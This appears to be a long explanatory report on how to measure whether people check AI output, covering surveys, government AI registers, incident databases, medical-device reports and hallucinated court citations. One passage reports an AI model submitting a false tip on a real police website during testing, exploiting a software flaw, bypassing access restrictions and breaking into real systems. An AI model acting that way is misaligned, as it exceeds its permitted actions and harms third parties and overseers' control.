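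People may also overstate how careful they are. A clinician is responsible for the notes she signs, so admitting in a survey that she didn't read one means admitting to a breach of duty. The pressure to misreport can also change over time. Allen suggests that employees and managers may once have played down their AI use because of security worries, and that executives may now exaggerate it to seem efficient. Similarly, after a few well-publicised mistakes, more people might feel obliged to say that they check everything, and reported checking could rise even as actual checking fell.

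### The list experiment

Researchers who study embarrassing or illegal behaviour can reduce this last error with a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to something without telling anyone that they did it.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 2,000 office workers into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements about the past month, such as "I worked through lunch" and "I attended a training course". Each person reports how many of the statements are true, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a list that adds a fifth statement, "I passed on something an AI system wrote without checking it." If the first group averages 1.60 true statements and the second averages 1.78, the researcher can attribute the difference of 0.18 to the fifth statement, because the groups were chosen at random, and estimate that 18 per cent of the workers passed on unchecked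 AI output.

The researcher could also ask a third group the question directly. If 11 per cent admitted the behaviour, the seven-point difference would be an estimate of the share of people who conceal it.

This privacy makes the estimate much noisier, because people vary in how many of the harmless statements apply to them. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 18 per cent runs from about 9 to 27 per cent. Even the seven points of concealment could then be due to chance, and tracking changes from one year to the next would take much larger groups. The researcher also has to choose the harmless statements carefully, because someone to whom all five statements apply would reveal the sensitive one by answering "five", and may say "four" instead.

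List experiments correct only for concealment. The claims employee would leave the fifth statement out of his total if he believed that four seconds counts as a check, and so would the claims handler who doesn't know that her software contains AI.

### Questions that would come closer

None of Goldschlag's 11 recommendations for better official statistics on AI would add a question about review. They mainly concern adoption, jobs and skills. But he recommends running the BTOS supplement every year and adding AI questions to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households. Either survey could include a few questions about supervision.

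It would help to ask about the last real case instead of habits, since "Do you usually check?" invites people to describe the worker they would like to be. Four questions might go like this:

1. *"Think of the last time an AI system produced something in your work that affected another person. If it had contained a serious mistake that nobody noticed, what is the worst that could realistically have happened?"* The answers would range from a minor inconvenience to serious injury or loss of liberty. This would separate high-stakes tasks from the rest, which none of the national surveys does. It would miss any AI that the worker didn't recognise, and any harm that she couldn't foresee because it would happen in another department.

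2. *"Before anyone acted on it, what did you compare it with?"* The options could be the original records, another source, what you already knew, or nothing. The clinician would choose the original records and the claims employee would have to choose nothing, unless he lied. The question is harder to answer flatteringly by accident than one about "reviewing". It would miss a later check by a colleague, and it couldn't show whether the comparison was good enough to reveal a mistake.

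3. *"On your last full working day, how many cases like this did you handle, and about how long did you spend on each?"* This matters because a survey of workers counts people, not decisions. Suppose 50 respondents do high-stakes work with AI. Forty of them check everything and handle five cases a day each, and the other ten check nothing and handle 100 each. Only 20 per cent of these workers fail to check, but they handle 1,000 of the 1,200 cases, or 83 per cent. The question would miss inattention, though, and people remember durations badly.

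4. *"In the past three months, has anyone independently rechecked a sample of decisions that your organisation made with AI? If so, how many did they recheck, and how many had serious mistakes?"* This one is for employers. It is the only one of the four that could produce an error rate, and an answer of "nobody has" would itself be useful. It would miss staff who use AI secretly, and mistakes that the second reviewer overlooked as well. A firm that had found many mistakes might also prefer not to answer, even with a promise of confidentiality, so the replies could come mostly from firms with good results.

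## What must organisations report about AI use and AI failures?

Surveys are voluntary, but some governments require organisations to disclose how they use AI, and some laws require them to report harm it causes. So far, these rules apply mainly to public bodies and makers of regulated products such as medical devices. A private insurer like the one in the claims office example has to report almost nothing.

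### The US federal inventory

US federal agencies must send a list of their AI uses every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. The combined inventory for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half were in operation or on trial, and most of the rest were still in development.

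Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the agency describes in each entry the problem the AI system should solve, the expected benefits and what the system produces. It also reports the system's stage of development, the supplier, the data used to train or test it and whether the use is "high-impact". If a high-impact use is already in full operation, the agency must answer nine more questions, including whether anyone tested the system beforehand, whether someone independent reviewed it and whether people can appeal against the result.

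Federal policy requires suitable human oversight of high-impact uses, but none of the nine questions covers what that oversight consists of. The closest two are about whether operators have had enough training and whether the system has a fail-safe. If a federal agency ran the claims office, it could truthfully answer yes to both while its employee spent four seconds on each file. The form also has no field for the number of decisions, so the office would still be a single entry if it went from 400 to 4,000 claims a day.

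Agencies can report 20 common uses of AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code, which spares them thousands of trivial entries. They must still list any high-impact use separately, but that depends on someone noticing that an ordinary tool is being used for something serious. For example, an official who starts using the office chatbot to summarise disability files may not think of it as a new use of AI.

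Intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research are exempt from the AI inventory requirement. The Defense Department doesn't have to submit an inventory either, but its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had 378 AI uses as of February (GAO, *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, 2026). GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

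Even the growth of the inventory is hard to interpret. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 per cent in a year, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, reports 69 per cent. They use different totals for 2024, 1,757 uses and about 2,130 respectively, probably because agencies added entries after the 2024 inventory first came out.

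A change in NASA's reporting also distorts the total. Its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research projects that it previously left out. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that the government would have added about 1,000 uses without NASA. Leaving NASA out of both years reduces the growth from 69 per cent to about 50 per cent, and other agencies may have changed their reporting too.

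### When is AI the "principal basis" for a decision?

Under federal policy, a use is high-impact if the AI output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. In the 2025 inventory, agencies marked 445 uses (12 per cent) as high-impact. The year before, they marked 351 (about 16 per cent) under a broader test, which covered uses where AI "significantly influenced" the outcome.

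Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies classed 175 of the riskier ones as high-impact and downgraded 32, including a system that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They put another 110 uses in a new category for uses that are presumed high-impact because of their type, but that the agency has decided are not.

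These judgments may be correct. An FBI agent who reads every threat relies very little on the software that sorts them. But whether AI is the principal basis for a decision depends on what the person does, which the inventory doesn't record. The manager of a federal claims office could argue that the employee's approval was the basis for each payment. To classify the system as high-impact, she would have to admit that the approval was a formality. The policy allows agencies to call a use high-impact even if a person oversees it, but the "principal basis" test still makes it easiest to exclude the uses where human review is nominal.

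Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover many harmless uses, but an agency could apply it without first judging how good its own oversight is.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or stop them. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around that date, adding details or removing the high-impact label. A fall in the number of high-impact uses next year could therefore mean that agencies have shut down risky systems or that they have relabelled them. According to Brookings, more than 85 per cent of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the information about managing risks that OMB told agencies to provide. A blank field could mean that the agency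 never did the test, or only that nobody filled in the form.

### What the auditors found

GAO has repeatedly found gaps in the inventories. Its first government-wide review, *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that reported any AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

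The most detailed audit is GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), which examined the internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as exempt research, so the public could have seen at most 61. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. Nearly a tenth, for example, didn't give the system's status, such as whether it was already in operation.

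Some of the most consequential uses were missing from the inventory. The IRS's criminal investigators used several AI tools to gather online information for building cases, and none was listed. The responsible officials knew about the agency's AI rules but thought they didn't cover tools supplied by contractors. In another case, IRS officials didn't know that a company checking taxpayers' identities used AI to do it, so they could neither report nor supervise that use.

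The audit also shows how a register can exaggerate growth. The IRS reported ten AI uses in August 2022, but GAO found 43 others that had started before then and entered the internal inventory only later. Counting these, the number of uses rose from about 53 to 126 in under three years. That is somewhat more than double, but without the late entries the increase appears to be more than twelvefold. Some delays were long. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify employees who might be security threats, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

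An inventory can also hide growth in AI use when one entry covers several uses. The IRS developed a system to select tax returns for audit in a research programme, and two other parts of the agency later adopted it to choose which taxpayers to audit for non-compliance. All three uses share one entry. IRS officials defended this because the uses have similar goals, but GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. In early 2025 the IRS stopped checking the quality of entries because it had lost staff, which made the inventory less reliable while the agency was planning to use more AI.

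Better compliance with reporting requirements would still leave gaps in what organisations disclose. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, but the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

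### Britain and Australia

Britain collects more useful information. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly, though they can leave out sensitive details. On the form, departments describe how often staff use the tool, how it fits into the decision and what people review. These answers could begin to show how much work departments delegate to the tools and how they oversee it. But departments answer in their own words, so one may report 3,000 cases a month and another that staff use the tool "regularly". They also describe how the process should work, and nobody routinely checks whether it works that way in practice.

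Australia asks each government body for one general statement about its AI use rather than a record for each tool. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101, although they may have missed some with unusual titles. The median statement was about 500 words long and was written at a university reading level.

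About 92 per cent of the statements mentioned some way of monitoring AI, but Pan and colleagues found that the statements generally asserted human oversight without explaining how it worked. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote that "final decisions or actions are made by a human". The statements rarely said what rules reviewers follow or how often they intervene. An organisation could publish the same sentence as Services Australia whether its staff overrule AI in one case out of ten or never.

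The Australian statements also exclude software that follows fixed rules, because it doesn't meet the definition of AI. This matters in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme used automated income averaging to raise unlawful welfare debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Pan and colleagues point out that a rule can also come from a model's analysis of data. An agency that turns the model's findings into a fixed formula may no longer have to disclose the system, even though any errors in the data remain. The British standard avoids this problem because it covers algorithms in general.

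Many public bodies also depend on suppliers for information about the AI they use. More than 600 US public-sector organisations belong to the GovAI Coalition, which asks companies that sell AI to local governments to complete a form of 23 open questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Officials wanted to assess risks, but many suppliers regarded the forms as marketing or a harmless formality. The answers often lacked the detail about testing and governance that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, so a city could copy a supplier's optimistic answers into its public record even if neither had tested the system.

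### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act goes further because it also applies to private organisations. Its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit, deciding who gets public benefits and setting prices for health insurance. An organisation that uses such a system must:

- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the competence, training and authority to do so
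- monitor how it works, and stop using it if it appears to be dangerous
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell the supplier and the authorities if it finds a serious incident

The supplier must then investigate the incident and report it to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or sooner if someone has died. A serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

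None of these duties applies yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The first full year of data for the listed uses will therefore be 2028, and for some time the figures will partly reflect older systems coming under the rules.

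The Act will also create a public database of high-risk systems, but it will not list most of the organisations that use them. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system counts as the supplier and must register it. If the bank buys a system from a software company instead, only that company must register it, so a reader cannot tell whether one bank uses the system or 500. Public authorities must register as users, but those working in policing, migration and border control do so in a section that the public cannot see.

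Many consequential private uses of AI will never appear in the database because they are not on the high-risk list. The list covers pricing health insurance but does not mention paying private claims, so a claims office's use of AI probably falls outside it. The list also covers a court that uses AI to research the law, but not a lawyer who drafts a brief with a chatbot.

| Register | Who reports | What it records about human oversight | Number of decisions |
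|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Training, fail-safes and appeals, for high-impact uses in operation | Not recorded |
| UK records | Central government departments and some other public bodies | A description of what people review | Requested, in any form |
| Australian statements | Most national government bodies, except defence and intelligence | Usually a general assurance | Not recorded |
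| EU database (from December 2027) | Suppliers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them | A summary of the public body's impact assessment | Not recorded |

The EU's rules on logs and competent overseers cover what happens inside an organisation, which most of the registers leave out. But the logs stay with the organisation unless an authority asks for them. Authorities could start to measure oversight by requesting logs from a random sample of lenders every year. If they requested logs only after complaints, they would mostly see cases that had already gone wrong.

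### How incident databases collect failures

Two public collections try to cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, relies mainly on people to submit news articles and other published reports. Editors decide whether each report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event into one incident. The database contains more than 1,000 incidents.

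The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software searches news articles worldwide for AI incidents and hazards, then sorts and groups the articles using AI. The monitor records several hundred incidents and hazards a month, far more than the AI Incident Database. The totals differ because the two collect and group reports differently, so neither figure is an estimate of how often AI does harm.

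Both depend on someone publishing the story first. Journalists will write about a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, but they are unlikely to hear about a patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for a scan. Fabricated citations are well represented because lawyers file them in public court records. Many other incidents involve deepfakes or fraud, where somebody used AI to cause harm on purpose. These do not show that a hospital or bank failed to supervise its AI systems. A researcher tracking poorly supervised use would have to remove them, and would then often find no mention in the remaining news articles of whether anyone had checked the output.

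### Medical devices

Manufacturers and hospitals must report serious problems with medical devices, so these reports do not depend on journalists. A manufacturer must normally tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can also report problems voluntarily.

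These rules are better suited to a pump that breaks down than to software that gives a wrong answer. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist misses it too, and another hospital finds the cancer 18 months later. To identify the AI's error, somebody there would have to obtain the old scan, see that the tumour was visible and find out that the first hospital had used AI. Even then, the first hospital might not consider the case a malfunction, because nobody expected the software to find every tumour.

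Reports that do reach the FDA go into a database that covers all kinds of devices and has no simple marker for AI, so researchers have to match them to a separate list of more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. A match shows only that the device contains AI, and the fault may have been in a cable or a screen. The database also leaves out most software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, which generally includes tools that draft clinical notes. If the clinician had missed the wrong dose of blood thinner, the manufacturer would probably have had no duty to report it.

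The FDA warns against using the number of reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare one device with another. Many problems go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often each device is used. Ten reports about a system that has analysed 5,000 scans would be much more worrying than ten about a system that has analysed five million.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

An AI failure can stay hidden for a long time even when evidence of it exists. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form and indicated it might have information about a case. The police first learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic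 told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days later. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a login token. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal impact, and the police account supports this for the Philadelphia tip. The company has not named the organisations in its examples, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it makes the other cases hard for outsiders to check.

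The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also stopped detectives from seeing the tip and asking who had sent it. Only Anthropic had the records that connected the form to an AI model. Most organisations that use AI agents would be less likely to find such a case, because they keep fewer records and have less reason to search them. A detective who did receive a false tip might assume it came from an unreliable member of the public.

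Delays like this one also distort trends. A count of known incidents made in September would have missed the Philadelphia case, which a December count would include under July. Recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were, and a fair comparison has to allow the same time for reports to arrive for each month.

The number of reported AI failures also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and later found a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. A company that hadn't searched would have reported no cases and looked safer.

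### What a rising count can mean

The number of reported incidents is the result of several things that can change separately:

reports = D × e × m × r

D is the number of tasks people delegate to AI, e is the share in which the AI makes a serious error, m is the share of those errors that people miss, and r is the share of missed errors that somebody reports. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that e is 1 per cent throughout.

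| Situation | Tasks (D) | Errors missed (m) | Missed errors reported (r) | Reports | Reports per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 10% | 5% | 50 | 50 |
| More use | 2 million | 10% | 5% | 100 | 50 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 10% | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| Worse oversight | 1 million | 20% | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Worse oversight, less reporting | 1 million | 20% | 2.5% | 50 | 50 |

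The number of reports doubles in three of these situations, but oversight has become worse in only one. A *denominator*, the total number of cases in which something could have gone wrong, helps to tell these situations apart. If the number of tasks has also doubled, the rate is unchanged and growing use explains the extra reports. The total harm has still doubled, but reviewers are no more careless than before.

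Knowing the denominator does not show whether reporting increased or oversight got worse, because either could raise the rate to 100 per million. A new reporting law, a well-publicised lawsuit or a journalist who starts to specialise in AI could each raise the rate by increasing reporting. To tell which happened, someone would have to check a random sample of finished tasks and count the errors people had missed, including any that nobody reported.

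In the last situation, reviewers miss twice as many errors but the number of reports stays the same. This could easily happen, because an office that stops checking AI output also becomes less likely to discover its mistakes later. In the claims office, the employee rarely notices an error, and most claimants who receive a wrong refusal don't know that an AI system recommended it. A steady or falling number of reports is therefore weak evidence that oversight is working.

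None of the registers supplies the number of tasks done with AI, the missing denominator for an incident rate. The US inventory counts systems, so dividing incidents by its 3,611 entries would treat a pilot project with ten users the same as a system that screens millions of tax returns. The "frequency and scale" answers in the British records are closer to a task count, but they cover only part of the government, while the incident databases mostly cover the private sector. A useful rate would require incidents and tasks from the same organisations over the same period.

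### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has much better denominators because airlines and regulators record departures and flying hours, so they can tell whether the accident rate is rising or people are simply flying more. Pilots and airlines must report accidents, and the industry also collects reports of events that could have ended badly.

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go straight to the regulator, which could punish the people involved. Staff remove names before sharing the reports. Someone who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections matter because the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it.

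Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they can expose a problem before anyone dies. Near-miss reports would also be useful for AI because they record the errors that people catch. The clinician who corrected the dose from 10 milligrams to 5 had a near miss, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, since nobody came to harm. If her hospital recorded 90 such corrections, then rechecked all the notes from the same period and found another ten serious errors, it would know that clinicians had missed about 10 per cent of the errors it could identify. Few organisations have any estimate of this share, which is m in the formula above.

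Near-miss reports alone are as ambiguous as any other count of corrections. A rise could mean that the AI system is making more mistakes or that people are catching more of them, and a year without reports could mean that the system is excellent or that staff are inattentive.

Even in aviation, voluntary reports don't provide reliable rates, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. Investigators can at least be fairly sure how many airliners have crashed. Nobody has a comparable count of wrongly refused insurance claims, because a wrong refusal usually looks the same as a correct one until someone reopens the file.

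## What traces does unchecked AI work leave in public documents?

Outsiders can look for signs of AI use in published documents even if the writers never mention it. Software can often recognise wording typical of language models, and models sometimes make mistakes that people rarely make, such as citing a court case that doesn't exist. Both signs suggest that someone used a model, but an invented case also suggests that nobody looked it up before filing the document.

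### AI text in official documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for AI-written text in 3,068 documents from ten government-related sources, four American and six Chinese. The documents date from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and from January 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified each document passage by passage and reported the share of text it attributed to AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan averaged these shares within each source, then across each country's sources.

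In 2021 the averages were at or near zero for all ten sources. By 2026 the average was 0.05 for the American sources (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11) and 0.07 for the Chinese ones (0.02 to 0.12). The intervals overlap so much that the figures don't show which country's officials use AI more. These five sources had the highest averages in 2026:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI | 95% interval |
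|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| DARPA, the US military research agency (news) | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The first four results are statistically significant, but DARPA's is not. The other five sources averaged 0.01 or less. They include the Federal Register, where US agencies publish rules, and policy documents from China's cabinet, the State Council.

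Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing in the United States appears mainly in essays and publicity, while in China it appears closer to policymaking. The evidence for the claim about China is thin. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's rules on AI services, but the sample mixes those rules with news and commentary from the agency's website. Formal documents from the State Council and other ministries contained almost no detectable AI text. The agency may be using AI for its news items and not for its rules.

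The method can still cover parts of government that official registers miss. *Military Review* and DARPA both belong to the US Defense Department, which doesn't have to submit an AI inventory. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose checking a fixed set of sources every month and using any change to decide where to look more closely, for example by interviewing officials or searching procurement records. They advise against confident claims about any single document.

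### What the detector can get wrong

A detector can mistake human writing for AI writing. The 2021 documents are a good test for this error because hardly any of them could contain chatbot text, and Pangram flagged almost nothing in them. But the result applies to newer documents only if people still write as they did in 2021, and officials who regularly read AI text may have picked up some of its phrasing.

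The old documents can't show how much AI text Pangram misses, because they contained almost none. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that found Pangram robust to paraphrasing, so it may do better. But an agency that knew about the monitoring could try to disguise its AI text. A fall in the flagged share could then mean less AI use, better disguise or a new model whose style the detector doesn't recognise.

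The detector may also miss more AI text in one language than in another, which would distort comparisons between them. Pangram's developers report strong results in Chinese, but there is little independent testing. If the detector found 90 per cent of AI text in English and only 60 per cent in Chinese, the measured averages of 0.05 for English and 0.07 for Chinese would correspond to true averages of about 0.06 and 0.12. Pangram also helped to fund the study, so an independent test of its performance in Chinese would be especially useful.

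Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI was used, not whether anyone checked its output. If the clinician's notes were public, it would flag the one in which she had carefully corrected the dose. If AI recommended every one of the insurer's refusals, but the insurer sent them in a standard letter that a person wrote years ago, the detector would find nothing. Many of the flagged documents also have low stakes, such as DARPA's announcement of a prize competition.

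### Court filings with invented citations

An invented citation is better evidence that nobody checked, because anyone who looked for the case would have failed to find it. Lawyers did cite non-existent cases before language models, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes this as rare.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a US injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

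Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has been collecting court cases involving AI-invented material since April 2025. His database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

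A case therefore enters the database only if somebody notices the problem, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. If an opponent spots a false citation and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, there may be nothing to find. Judges also can't always tell where a false citation came from. Law360 Canada reported 111 Canadian decisions that flagged non-existent cases between January 2024 and March 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of them and did not settle the question in the other 29.

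About 60 per cent of the filings in Charlotin's database came from people representing themselves and 40 per cent from lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) similarly attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors.

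Comparing the groups requires knowing how many documents each one files. People representing themselves brought about 17 per cent of US federal civil cases in 2025, excluding cases brought by prisoners, so they seem over-represented in the database. But the database also covers state courts and dozens of other countries, where their share may be very different. Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers usually can't use commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

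Lawyers have a professional duty to check their work, so their 40 per cent is better evidence of oversight at work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined a sample of 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Large firms may check more carefully, or they may use legal research tools that invent fewer cases.

### Is the problem shrinking?

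The quarterly number of cases in Charlotin's database has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. On 17 May the database contained 1,455 cases. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, about 1,600 of the decisions now in the database were already public by then, so roughly one in ten of them was missing. The third quarter was only 14 per cent below the second, and late additions could account for much of that difference. They are less likely to explain all of the fourth quarter's fall, because cases have been appearing at about half the third quarter's rate.

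Charlotin's explanation is plausible for this year, but models have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25 per cent with early models to 1.23 per cent with a model from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

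If better models explain the fall, we cannot infer from it that lawyers have become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-drafted briefs without checking any. If the model invents a case in 10 per cent of briefs, 100 will contain evidence that nobody checked them. If a new model does so in 1 per cent, only ten will, even though the lawyers are just as careless. Clients are safer from invented cases, but counting briefs that contain them has become a worse way to measure oversight.

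The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. A brief can cite a real case but misquote it, give the wrong page or claim it supports an argument when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues planted these kinds of errors, along with invented cases, in excerpts from old briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best, an agent using GPT-5, found 84.4 per cent of all errors but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but at that level of accuracy a researcher who ran the agent on every filing would still have to check its warnings by hand.

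### How many AI-drafted filings are there?

Charlotin's view of the total seems to have changed. In July 2025, when he had 206 cases, he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" (MPR News, 2025). By November 2026, when he had 11 times as many cases, he told Robert that there weren't that many, "all things considered". Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) similarly suggests that the count, then 719, could be "just a drop in the ocean" of US litigation. But to estimate how often people check AI's work, the count should be compared with the number of filings that AI helped to write, rather than with all lawsuits.

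In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) give a first estimate of how common those are. They took a random sample of 200 federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from each year between 2019 and 2026, and ran all 1,600 through Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. The share then rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18.0 per cent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the latest figure runs from about 13 to 24 per cent. Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had written it, so the 18 per cent isn't comparable with the government averages of 5 and 7 per cent.

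The Georgetown Law critique objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy rely on did not test Pangram on legal text. The objection is much weaker because Pangram flagged only one of their 800 older complaints, which are legal text. But the people who file complaints may have changed since then. The critique notes that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often, so false alarms could rise if more of these speakers now file without a lawyer.

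The sample probably has a bias in the other direction. It comes from a public archive of court documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. Complaints by people without lawyers are under-represented, so if those people use AI more, the true share is above 18 per cent.

Shah and Levy's records cover about 4.6 million federal civil cases over some 21 years, or a little over 200,000 a year. If 18 per cent of the complaints contain AI text, that is about 40,000 a year. In June, Charlotin's database had about 720 US federal cases. Even if all of those came from a single year, they would equal less than 2 per cent of the 40,000. This comparison is very rough because many invented citations appear in later documents, such as motions, which aren't in the 40,000. The database also includes only the citations that somebody caught.

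Researchers could estimate the real rate of invented citations by checking every citation in a random sample of AI-flagged filings. Shah and Levy list invented citations among the subjects they plan to study. There may be many citations to check. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a larger study of complaints by people without lawyers, found a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words in AI-flagged complaints and 4.40 in unflagged ones from the same period, excluding complaints written on standard forms.

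Case outcomes are a poor substitute for such a check. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found that courts dismissed AI-flagged complaints more often, but a judge can dismiss a weak claim even if its citations are all correct.

### Why courts are unusual

Several features of courts make this evidence possible. Many filings are public, and the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and usually a lawyer who can find them. A legal citation points to a specific decision in a public record. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that let anyone look up a citation. Judges often explain in a public decision what went wrong and who was responsible.

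We learn about unchecked citations because somebody else eventually checks them. Liu and colleagues describe this as a burden on opponents, clerks and judges, who have to spend time searching for cases that don't exist. If nobody does this work, the false citations go unnoticed. A defendant who never responds to a lawsuit won't check the claimant's citations, and a case that settles early may end before a judge has read them. State courts handle more than 90 per cent of US civil cases, but Charlotin's database had only about 340 state cases in June, fewer than half as many as federal ones.

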